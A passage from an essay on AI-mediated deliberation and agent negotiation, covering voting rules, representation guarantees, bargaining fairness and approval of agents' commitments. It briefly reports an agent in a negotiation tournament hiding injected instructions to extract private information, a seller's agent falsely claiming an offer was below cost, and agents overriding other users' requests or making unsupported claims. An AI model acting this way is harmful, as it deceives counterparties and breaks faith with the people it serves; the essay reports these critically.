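3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The people rank several such winners themselves, and the same rule picks one.
5. Each person criticises that statement in private. The system then drafts revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

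The voting rule is the Schulze method, another Condorcet method. When majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of majority wins, and each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. In the earlier cycle among nine agents, the chain from Monday through Tuesday to Thursday has margins of 3 and 5 votes, so its strength is 3. Thursday beats Monday directly by only 1 vote, so Monday ranks above Thursday. The method suits machine-written drafts because near-identical drafts don't split the vote.

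Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing website. In one experiment, they trained one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offered a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so professionals might have done better.

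The participants' criticisms improved the statements. In three further cohorts, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the team ran another test in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. Groups ranked those revisions below the ones that used the criticisms.

Opinions also moved closer together. Agreement here is the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 points. It rose by about eight points on average, and in one cohort the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. Mediation therefore had an effect that exposure to other views did not, but the mediator may not need to be a machine, because an exploratory analysis found similar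 convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

In groups that disagreed at first, an average of 29 per cent of members held the minority view. An analysis of the wording gave that view a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The team repeated the main results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike a real assembly, this one heard no expert evidence. The Habermas Machine cannot check facts, so a misinformed group may get a misinformed statement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*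 (2026) describes a study in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation.

### Giving a minority a veto

Minorities had influence on average in these experiments, but the voting rule does not guarantee it in every case. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that the Schulze method lets a slim majority override everyone else. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements that a group of five considers interchangeable, and one statement that insults two of the members. If the other three slightly prefer the insulting statement, it beats every neutral one by 3 votes to 2 and wins.

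Chooi and colleagues would require the winner to be in the proportional veto core. In a group of n people, a coalition T can block a statement if all its members prefer more than this share of the possible statements to it:

1 − |T|/n

In the example, either of the insulted members can block the insult alone, because a single member needs to prefer more than 80 per cent of the statements to it, and each of these two prefers 99 per cent. The other three cannot block a neutral statement even together, because they would need to prefer more than 40 per cent of the statements to it, and they prefer only 1 per cent.

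The protection depends on what the model tends to write. If half of its drafts were insults, the majority could block every neutral statement, because it would prefer 50 per cent of the drafts and needs only more than 40. The insulted members would need to prefer more than 60 per cent, so they could no longer block the insults. Whoever chooses the model therefore has some power over who gets a veto.

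The number of drafts matters too. The Habermas Machine picks each of its four finalists from only 16 drafts. Chooi and colleagues allow a small error, ε, which raises the share that a coalition needs. They prove that the number of drafts needed to reliably identify a suitable statement grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the error requires about four times as many drafts. In simulations with 100 invented voters, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements well outside the core. Statements that a language model wrote as compromises did well, unless the model was poorly tuned to the population.

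### A slate instead of one statement

A group that only wants to show what its members think can publish several statements, even contradictory ones. The online platform Polis does this by selecting from comments that participants submit. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) also let a language model write new statements.

The procedure uses the model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and to write statements that a group of a given size would rate as highly as possible. If k statements are to represent n people, each statement represents n/k of them. The procedure looks for the statement that gets the highest minimum rating from some group of n/k people. It assigns those people to the statement, sets them aside, and repeats the search with everyone else.

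Suppose 12 residents want three statements about the high street, so each statement represents four of them. They rate statements from 0 to 6:

| Statement | 4 cyclists | 4 shopkeepers | 4 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to cars | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep it open | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Close it at weekends | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If the residents proposed only the first two statements, no slate drawn from their proposals would include a statement the parents rate above 3. The model can add the third statement. The procedure then picks each statement once, so everyone has a statement they rate 6.

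Fish and colleagues prove that if the model performs both tasks perfectly, the slate always satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that the n people can be divided equally among the k statements so that there is no group of n/k or more people who all rate some other statement at or above a given level and their own statement below it. The slate without the weekend closure lacks this property, because all four parents rate that closure 6 and their own statement 3 or less.

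The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those on a list, but it doesn't protect smaller groups. If one shopkeeper became a cyclist, the other three would be too few to claim a statement. The procedure would group them with the fifth cyclist and, of these three statements, give them the weekend closure, which the shopkeepers rate only 2.

Real models also make mistakes. GPT-4o, which Fish and colleagues used, missed people's actual ratings by an average of 0.93 points on the same scale. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predicted ratings are never wrong by more than β points, and the model's statements always get at least a fraction γ of the support that the best possible statement would get. A group then has to be 1/γ times as large to have a valid complaint, and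 its members' ratings must fall short by more than 2β points. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can reduce the 2β. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, a complaint needs five residents instead of four, so the parents lose their protection. GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 doesn't establish that β is 1, because some individual errors may be much larger.

In a pilot, 100 US residents described their views on abortion, and the procedure produced five statements. Another 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers used the ratings to match 20 people to each one. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o was simply asked to write five representative statements, 78 people gave one of those answers. Most of the success therefore came from the model, and the social choice procedure improved the result modestly.

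Boehmer and colleagues' version divides up a fixed number of words, so an opinion held by nine people in ten gets nine tenths of the text. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving a city. Between 5 and 19 per cent of the alternative statements they tried gave some group a valid complaint against the slates it produced, compared with 13 to 68 per cent for simpler methods. GPT-4o supplied the ratings, so these tests measure predicted rather than reported satisfaction. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants also vote on each other's statements, and that organisers reject the slate if one of those statements reveals a violation.

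### Agents that speak for absent people

All these systems require people to write down their views, and the Habermas Machine also requires them to read, rank and criticise draft statements. An agent could do this work for them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define a faithful representative as one that leads to the same group decision as the person would have, and find that it is feasible to fine-tune a language model for this role. This test is lenient in a large group, because an agent can misreport the view of the person it represents without changing the decision.

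*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) ran agents that deliberate for their users on a public website. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions without asking the user first. In a discussion, the agent writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the proposed statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule, then picks a winner from the agents' rankings. Users can correct their agents at any time.

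The agents' opinions were so alike that the agents may often have been expressing the underlying model's view instead of the user's. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes, and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. The size of this difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through the site's own agents ever revised one.

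Research on digital twins, models built to answer as a particular person would, gives similar reasons for caution. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of people do not make a model faithful to the individual. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that a twin can behave realistically without being a valid substitute for a person in research.

Groups of agents can also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares groups of models with the human groups they imitated. Agents had to give a final answer, but people who lost interest kept their last answer, so the humans could look more divided than they were. The main comparison therefore used only groups in which every person had posted a message.

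*From Role to Person* (2026) recommends that an agent standing in for an absent colleague never impersonate that person or commit them to anything. Casting a binding vote would break the second rule. Even a perfectly faithful agent would leave out part of deliberation, because its principal doesn't hear the arguments and has less chance to be persuaded. Low and colleagues could not tell whether reading the results changed users' minds.

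### Agents that must give reasons

In argumentation, parties support their proposals with reasons that others can challenge. Dignum and Dignum listed it as absent from current agents. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a simple formal model of argumentation in 1995. It records which arguments attack which others. An argument stands if every argument attacking it is itself attacked by an argument that stands.

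Suppose one agent argues that patient 5 should get the last intensive-care bed because he is likely to survive. Another agent objects that patient 3 has only 48 hours to live without treatment. The first agent replies that a ventilator on another ward would save her. No one challenges the reply, so it defeats the objection and patient 5 gets the bed. If someone then points out that the ventilator is broken, the objection stands again and patient 5 loses his claim.

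*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested a less formal version in a simulated hospital. Two agents had three rounds to divide beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and operations among eight patients, and had to justify every proposal. One agent consulted a philosophical text on one of six ethical standards, such as helping the worst-off first. The other had either no ethical guidance or instructions to discriminate by characteristics such as race, age and gender. The 600 debates used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024.

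Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness can emerge from negotiation, because the agents' joint allocation can meet standards that neither agent would have met alone. Their results don't establish this, since they include a score for each agent's final allocation but none for a joint one. The two final allocations could also differ widely, so a hospital would still have to choose between them. When an agent guided to prioritise the worst-off negotiated with the biased agent, its final proposals met 59 per cent of the worst-off patient's needs on average, and the biased agent's met 6 per cent.

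In one debate that the paper reproduces round by round, negotiation made things worse. The hospital had 45 units of a medicine, but the agents' final proposals allocated 50 and 53. The worst-off patient's share of needs met fell from half in the guided agent's first proposal to a quarter. Chaki and colleagues acknowledge this as a negative example. The study had no comparison group of agents that negotiated without giving reasons, so it cannot show whether the reasons helped.

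### Does negotiation escape Arrow's theorem?

The study's debates fall outside the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. The study's title suggests that negotiation can get past the theorem, but the text is inconsistent, describing deliberation in one place as sidestepping the theorem and in another as navigating the constraint without resolving it.

A debate like the one between the hospital agents cannot be a counterexample to Arrow's theorem, because the theorem applies only to rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into a group ranking. The agents end with proposals instead of a ranking of all possible allocations. What they propose depends on what they write to each other, so agents with the same rankings might reach different results on different days. They may also fail to agree.

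Chaki and colleagues also blame the theorem when debates fail to reach a fully fair outcome, but the theorem limits general rules and does not stop two particular agents from agreeing. Handing out 53 units of a medicine when only 45 exist fails because it exceeds the supply. The hospital cases are hard because the six ethical standards recommend different allocations, and a single decision-maker who cared about all six would have the same problem. The theorem would apply if a designer turned the debate into a fixed rule that ranked every allocation using only the agents' rankings, and that rule would violate one of the theorem's conditions.

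### Agreement that hides disagreement

A machine-written compromise can hide a dispute. All 12 residents might endorse a statement that the high street should be "safe and welcoming for everyone" and still disagree about cars.

Low and colleagues found signs of this problem when they used two language models to judge ten ways of producing a group statement. The Schulze winners were the most representative overall, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements generated from a single prompt with an instruction to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges gave conflicting results on whether these statements still represented the participants. One chose them over a plain summary in 26 per cent of comparisons, and the other in 87 per cent.

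Some critics reject consensus as a target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. A system that maximises endorsement may therefore conflict with the free exchange Habermas had in mind. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen relationships between the people deliberating. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who communicate only through a mediator may miss the chance to build such relationships.

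They also reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of a discussion without sharing every view in it. In a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), some of the same researchers suggest writing statements that list what the group agrees on and what it doesn't. The residents' statement could record that they all want an exemption for disabled people but disagree about weekday traffic. The council would then know which question to put to a vote.

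*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) goes further and argues that AI should only help people discover agreement that already exists, for example by showing them accurate charts of what others think, and should not write consensus statements at all. The paper cites evidence that such charts increased consensus between supporters of different parties. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that uses AI personas to teach people to find consensus themselves. These approaches avoid attributing statements to people that they did not make. However, reading each other's opinions did not bring participants in the DeepMind experiments closer to agreement, so a group that has to act may still want an AI-written draft to discuss.

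## When does a fair and stable agreement fail human values?

An agreement can meet every fairness standard in bargaining theory, give no party a reason to abandon it, and still be one that people should reject. The standards take four things as given: who counts as a party, what each party gets if talks fail, how well each party bargains, and what each party wants. If any of these is unjust or mistaken, the agreement will be bad even if it is calculated correctly.

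*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu et al., 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, distinguishes aligning an AI system with people's instructions, intentions or preferences from aligning it with values, which requires the system to tell right from wrong. Bargaining solutions and voting rules work on preferences, so the claim that they also serve human values needs a separate argument.

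### People without a seat

Suppose two delivery firms negotiate through agents to share a depot and run lorries through the night. Each firm gains $50,000 a year. The deal is efficient, equal and stable for the two firms. But 200 households along the road lose sleep. Each would want $300 a year to put up with it, which comes to $60,000 for all of them.

If the households had one agent with the right to refuse, the three parties would have a net gain of $40,000 to share. The Nash bargaining solution would give each party a third of it, so the firms would pay the households $73,333. If every household had its own agent, there would be 202 parties, and each would gain about $198. The firms would then give up nearly all of their gain. Including the households is clearly right, but the division depends on how many agents represent them, and bargaining theory doesn't determine how many agents they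 should have. Giving every household a veto would also let any one of them block the depot.

Some people have no agent because a company sets the terms for everyone. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes an Oxford analysis of more than 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings fell from over £22 to just over £19, after inflation and before costs. Uber said it did not recognise the figures, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. But the algorithm has information about both sides of every trip, while the passenger and the driver each see one number and have nobody to bargain for them.

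Even people with an agent in every bargain may have no say in the terms that become standard. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that nobody authorises the going prices and customs that emerge from thousands of agents' deals, even though a person authorises each deal. In an experiment he worked on, groups of language-model agents earned rewards for picking the same name as their partner. A group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had that preference on its own, so checking the agents one by one would have missed it.

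### Bargaining from an unjust starting point

Two farms can build a shared reservoir that supplies 100 units of water a year, and their agents have to divide the water. If the agents don't agree, the lower farm gets nothing. The upper farm still gets some water from an old ditch, which the upper farm's former owners dug across the lower farm's land without permission.

If utility is simply the amount of water, the Nash solution gives each farm its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus:

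upper farm's share = d₁ + (100 − d₁ − d₂)/2

Here d₁ is what the upper farm gets without an agreement and d₂ is what the lower farm gets, which is 0. The more water the ditch carries, the more of the new reservoir the upper farm receives:

| Upper farm's water without a deal | Surplus | Upper farm's share | Lower farm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
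| 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

Each extra unit in the ditch moves half a unit of the reservoir to the upper farm. Switching to the egalitarian or Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution doesn't help, since both give the same divisions here. Both also measure gains from the disagreement point, so they take the wrong as given.

The Nash solution can even reward threats. Suppose that without an agreement, the upper farm would get 40 units from the ditch and the lower farm would get 20 from its spring, which leads to a division of 60 to 40. If the upper farm can credibly threaten to block the spring, losing 10 units itself, the disagreement payoffs become 30 and 0, and the division becomes 65 to 35. The upper farm gains 5 units without blocking the spring. The philosopher John Rawls objected to bargaining theory because a division according to each side's power to threaten is not a conception of justice.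 Amartya Sen similarly argued in 1970 that workers who would otherwise starve may agree to terrible pay, but their agreement does not make the pay acceptable.

One remedy, which follows the philosopher David Gauthier, is to calculate the division from a corrected starting point, where neither side benefits from having made the other worse off. Without the ditch, each farm would get 50. If the ditch supplies 40, the upper farm would still accept 50. If it supplies 60, the upper farm will refuse, and the lower farm needs a court to close the ditch.

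Someone also has to decide which wrongs count, and a solver can't do that. The present owner of the upper farm may have bought it in good faith, at a price that included the water. An agent that enters 40 just because the ditch supplies 40 has already decided in favor of the current division of water.

### Better agents for those who can pay

When Anthropic tested its agents on real trades in Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Each deal could still leave both sides better off, so neither would have a reason to undo it. Baronchelli points out that the people who did worse had no way to see the deal they might have had.

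People with money have always been able to hire better negotiators, and AI agents may leave that advantage much as it is, narrow it or widen it. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran the tournament of 180,000 negotiations, told the Financial Times that capable models could give professional skill to people who never had the time or money for it, but that the gap could grow if the best-resourced people get most of the strongest agents. A tenant with a decent agent is better off than one without, but may be further behind a landlord who used to haggle in person and now has the best model available.

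Having no agent may become a disadvantage before any bargaining starts. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable products and papers. The models favoured those with machine-written descriptions, more strongly than human judges did. A person who writes their own job application could lose to someone whose agent wrote theirs.

Sellers can also use better predictions to gain at their customers' expense, and this can be hard to see. In a field experiment that Xie cites, researchers estimated that personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 per cent over the best single price and cut customers' total surplus by 23 per cent. Yet more than 60 per cent of customers got a lower price, so the scheme would have won a vote in which customers considered only their own bills.

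Anthropic's researchers have suggested certifying agents, as brokers are certified through licensing exams, and testing whether an agent has understood its client. Certification would exclude the worst agents, but the rest would still range from good to excellent. A marketplace could go further and supply every user with the same model, or a government could fund agents for people who can't afford one, as many governments do with lawyers. Neither would help much if wealthy users could move to a market that let them use their own agents.

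### Mistaken and harmful preferences

A nurse believes that jobs like hers pay £34,000, but other hospitals would pay her £40,000, and her own would pay up to £42,000. If both sides' agents use the Nash solution and hers enters £34,000 as the disagreement point, they settle at £38,000, halfway between that figure and her hospital's maximum. With the correct figure, they would settle at £41,000. She is delighted with £38,000 because she doesn't know she could have had £3,000 more.

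Her agent may have understood her perfectly, so this differs from the problem of agents that misjudge what their principals want. Better information would correct her mistake, but it would not correct all low expectations. Sen argued that people who have long been deprived often adjust their desires to what seems possible. An agent that faithfully pursues its principal's desires will then secure less for someone who has made this adjustment than for someone used to comfort.

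Other preferences are harmful even when they are well informed. Suppose three siblings use the VCG mechanism to choose a tenant for a flat they own together. One would value letting it to a particular couple at $500. The other two dislike the couple's religion, and would each value letting it to the same other applicant at $300. The mechanism picks the other applicant, because $600 is more than $500, and charges the two siblings $200 each. They have no incentive to misreport their values, and the mechanism counts their prejudice like any other preference. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended utilitarianism, wanted to exclude malicious preferences from the total for this reason, but a designer who does that is judging people's preferences as well as combining them.

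### Preferences, norms and reasonable agreement

The best argument for basing agents on people's preferences is that nobody has to appoint a moral authority. People disagree about how to live, and a developer who replaces their wishes with its own idea of what is good for them may be wrong about millions of them at once. Preferences also leave evidence, such as choices and complaints, that a developer can use to correct an agent.

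Some critics would start instead from social norms, which protect people who aren't part of the negotiation. Drivers stop at a crossing even when the pedestrian has nothing to offer them, and a rule against religious discrimination protects the couple without anyone having to weigh the siblings' dislike. Many norms also reflect lessons from past disputes that no single negotiation would reveal.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A pharmacist's role, for example, requires refusing to supply a dangerous dose however badly a customer wants it, and customers trust pharmacists partly for that reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one utility number can represent values that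 people can't fully compare, such as loyalty to a friend and a higher salary. An agent can follow the standards of its role without such a number.

Contractualists ask which principles people could reasonably agree to. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In the case of the two farms, equal shares would take exactly as much water from the upper farm as the ditch now takes from the lower farm, but the upper farm would lose only an advantage that came from a trespass. A contractualist could argue that the lower farm can reasonably reject a principle that rewards the trespass, while the upper farm has no equally good objection to equal shares. Under the same test, the delivery firms' neighbours also have standing to object, whether or not they have an agent.

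However, norms conflict, and then somebody has to choose among them. A norm of returning what was taken can conflict with a norm of respecting long possession, and the two farms can each cite one. A lawyer's duty to keep a client's secrets can conflict with a duty to warn someone in danger. Reasonable people also disagree about what can be reasonably rejected. As in the concert game, agents can fail to coordinate because each follows a different respectable standard of fairness. If stakeholders negotiate the standards, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, they face the earlier questions again, including who takes part and what happens if they don't agree.

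The critics can answer that people can vote on which rule they think is right, even if they would prefer another, just as a juror can vote to convict a defendant the juror would like to acquit. A majority can still be mistaken about which rule is right. People are also more likely to be impartial about a general rule than about their own case, since few farmers know which side of the next water dispute they will be on.

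This answer seems right, but it leaves many questions for social choice theory. Norms can determine who must be included in the negotiation and what the parties may not trade away. Within those limits, people's preferences are a good basis for dividing the water. When people dispute the norms themselves, they still need a fair way to choose between them.

### How hard should an agent push?

Lawyers have long had to serve a client while owing something to the other side. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how they do this. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish summary, cites two people with knowledge of the talks who said the company wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary, adds that the company is studying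 "negotiation norms" for models that negotiate with each other, including how to stay sceptical of the other agent without becoming paranoid.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's more general guidance, Askell and Carlsmith rank ethics above helpfulness when the two conflict. They ask Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. They also ask Claude to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous to it, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions.

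The lawyers' own rules are more permissive. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to the other side. A comment on the rule exempts most statements about what a client would settle for, because people don't ordinarily treat them as fact. In Erdogan and colleagues' work, the seller's agent told the buyer that a profitable offer was below cost, which would have broken this rule. Under the exemption, a lawyer could instead have said that the client wouldn't take the offer, even if that was untrue. An agent with a stricter standard of honesty could decline the offer without making either claim.

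The usual defence of hard bargaining, that the other side has an advocate too, works when two companies send equally good agents but fails when one side is a tired person typing on a phone. If an agent pushes less hard against weaker opponents, however, every opponent has a reason to seem weak. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to rules, but accept that rules make more sense where flexibility would invite manipulation. So some duties should be the same towards everyone, such as not lying about facts and not tampering with the other agent. For example, no client should be able to authorise prompt injection, which one agent in Vaccaro's tournament tried by hiding instructions in its messages to make the other agent reveal private information.

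Restraint may also do little harm to the client's results. In Project Swap, half of the agents for 201 employees were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing the cheapest model with a stronger one improved results about six times as much. Some cooperative agents accepted a book that their user ranked lower so that everyone would get one. An agent should have its user's permission before giving up something of the user's to help others.

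The books cost the employees little, but when the stakes are high, even a small advantage will tempt people to choose a ruthless agent, and a developer that makes its agents considerate may lose customers. Lawyers avoid much of this problem because the same rules bind all of them, so a client can't get a more dishonest lawyer just by changing firms. Agents will probably need common rules too, from the law or from the marketplaces where they trade.

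### Loyal agents and bad group results

Agents can be honest and loyal and still produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a navigation agent. The main road always takes 20 minutes. A side street takes n/50 minutes when n cars use it, so it is faster unless all 1,000 use it. Each agent serves its driver by choosing the side street, so every trip takes 20 minutes. This is a Nash equilibrium. If half of the agents chose the main road instead, the average trip would fall to 15 minutes, and people on the side street would have half the traffic. But somebody would have to decide which drivers take the slower road.

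Zeng and colleagues use traffic to illustrate another failure, in which agents put efficiency above fairness and increase inequality. The agents might, for instance, always send the extra cars through the poorest district. The survey sorts values into universal ones, those of a country or industry, and those of an organisation, with the broader ones limiting the narrower. A delivery company's agents could follow its own rules perfectly and still violate a city's idea of fairness. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers can't ensure alignment by checking one agent at a time, and must also look at how the agents interact and who has authority over what. However, their framework leaves out individuals' values, which are where most disputes between principals begin.

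*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested loyal agents in four environments where simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. With models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, groups got worse results in all four environments when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the task, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

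Separate agents also have to pass on information that a single agent already has, so loyalty may not be the main cause. Consistent with that explanation, preventing agents from placing a food order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. For the shared budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. A single agent for everyone is a good solution for colleagues ordering lunch, but a buyer and a seller would be reluctant to trust the same agent with both of their price limits.

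### Decisions for people to keep

An agent should get a person's approval before making a commitment that is large or hard to reverse, such as a lease, a job or a loan. Similarly, the American Bar Association's rules leave the decision whether to settle to the client, however skilled the lawyer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that agents with less human oversight have more room to misread what a user intended, and a final check can catch such errors before an agreement becomes binding. Requiring approval for every step would remove most of the benefit of an agent, and people who see fifty requests a day soon stop reading them. A user could instead set a spending limit for routine purchases and require approval for anything above it.

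The Financial Times report describes a related idea that Anthropic has explored, in which the user signs a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. The document should cover the price, what the agent may reveal, and what it may give away. The user should also have to approve any change to it, because a skilled opponent may find it easier to talk an agent out of its instructions than to negotiate a better price.

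People may approve a deal because they don't know a better one was possible. The nurse would happily approve £38,000, and a buyer would happily approve a price that a better agent could have lowered. A useful request for approval would therefore show comparable deals and the assumptions behind the offer, including the fallback that the agent entered for its principal.

The delivery firms' managers would also approve the night lorries, since other people have to live with the noise. A wider group than the people signing the deal should decide who counts as a party, which past wrongs to correct and which fairness rule a market uses. In most cases, those decisions belong to legislatures and courts. Candelon and colleagues add that a named person must be answerable for what a system does, because in a long chain of defensible choices everyone can sincerely say they decided nothing. For the households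 by the depot, that would mean having someone to call who has the power to stop the lorries.
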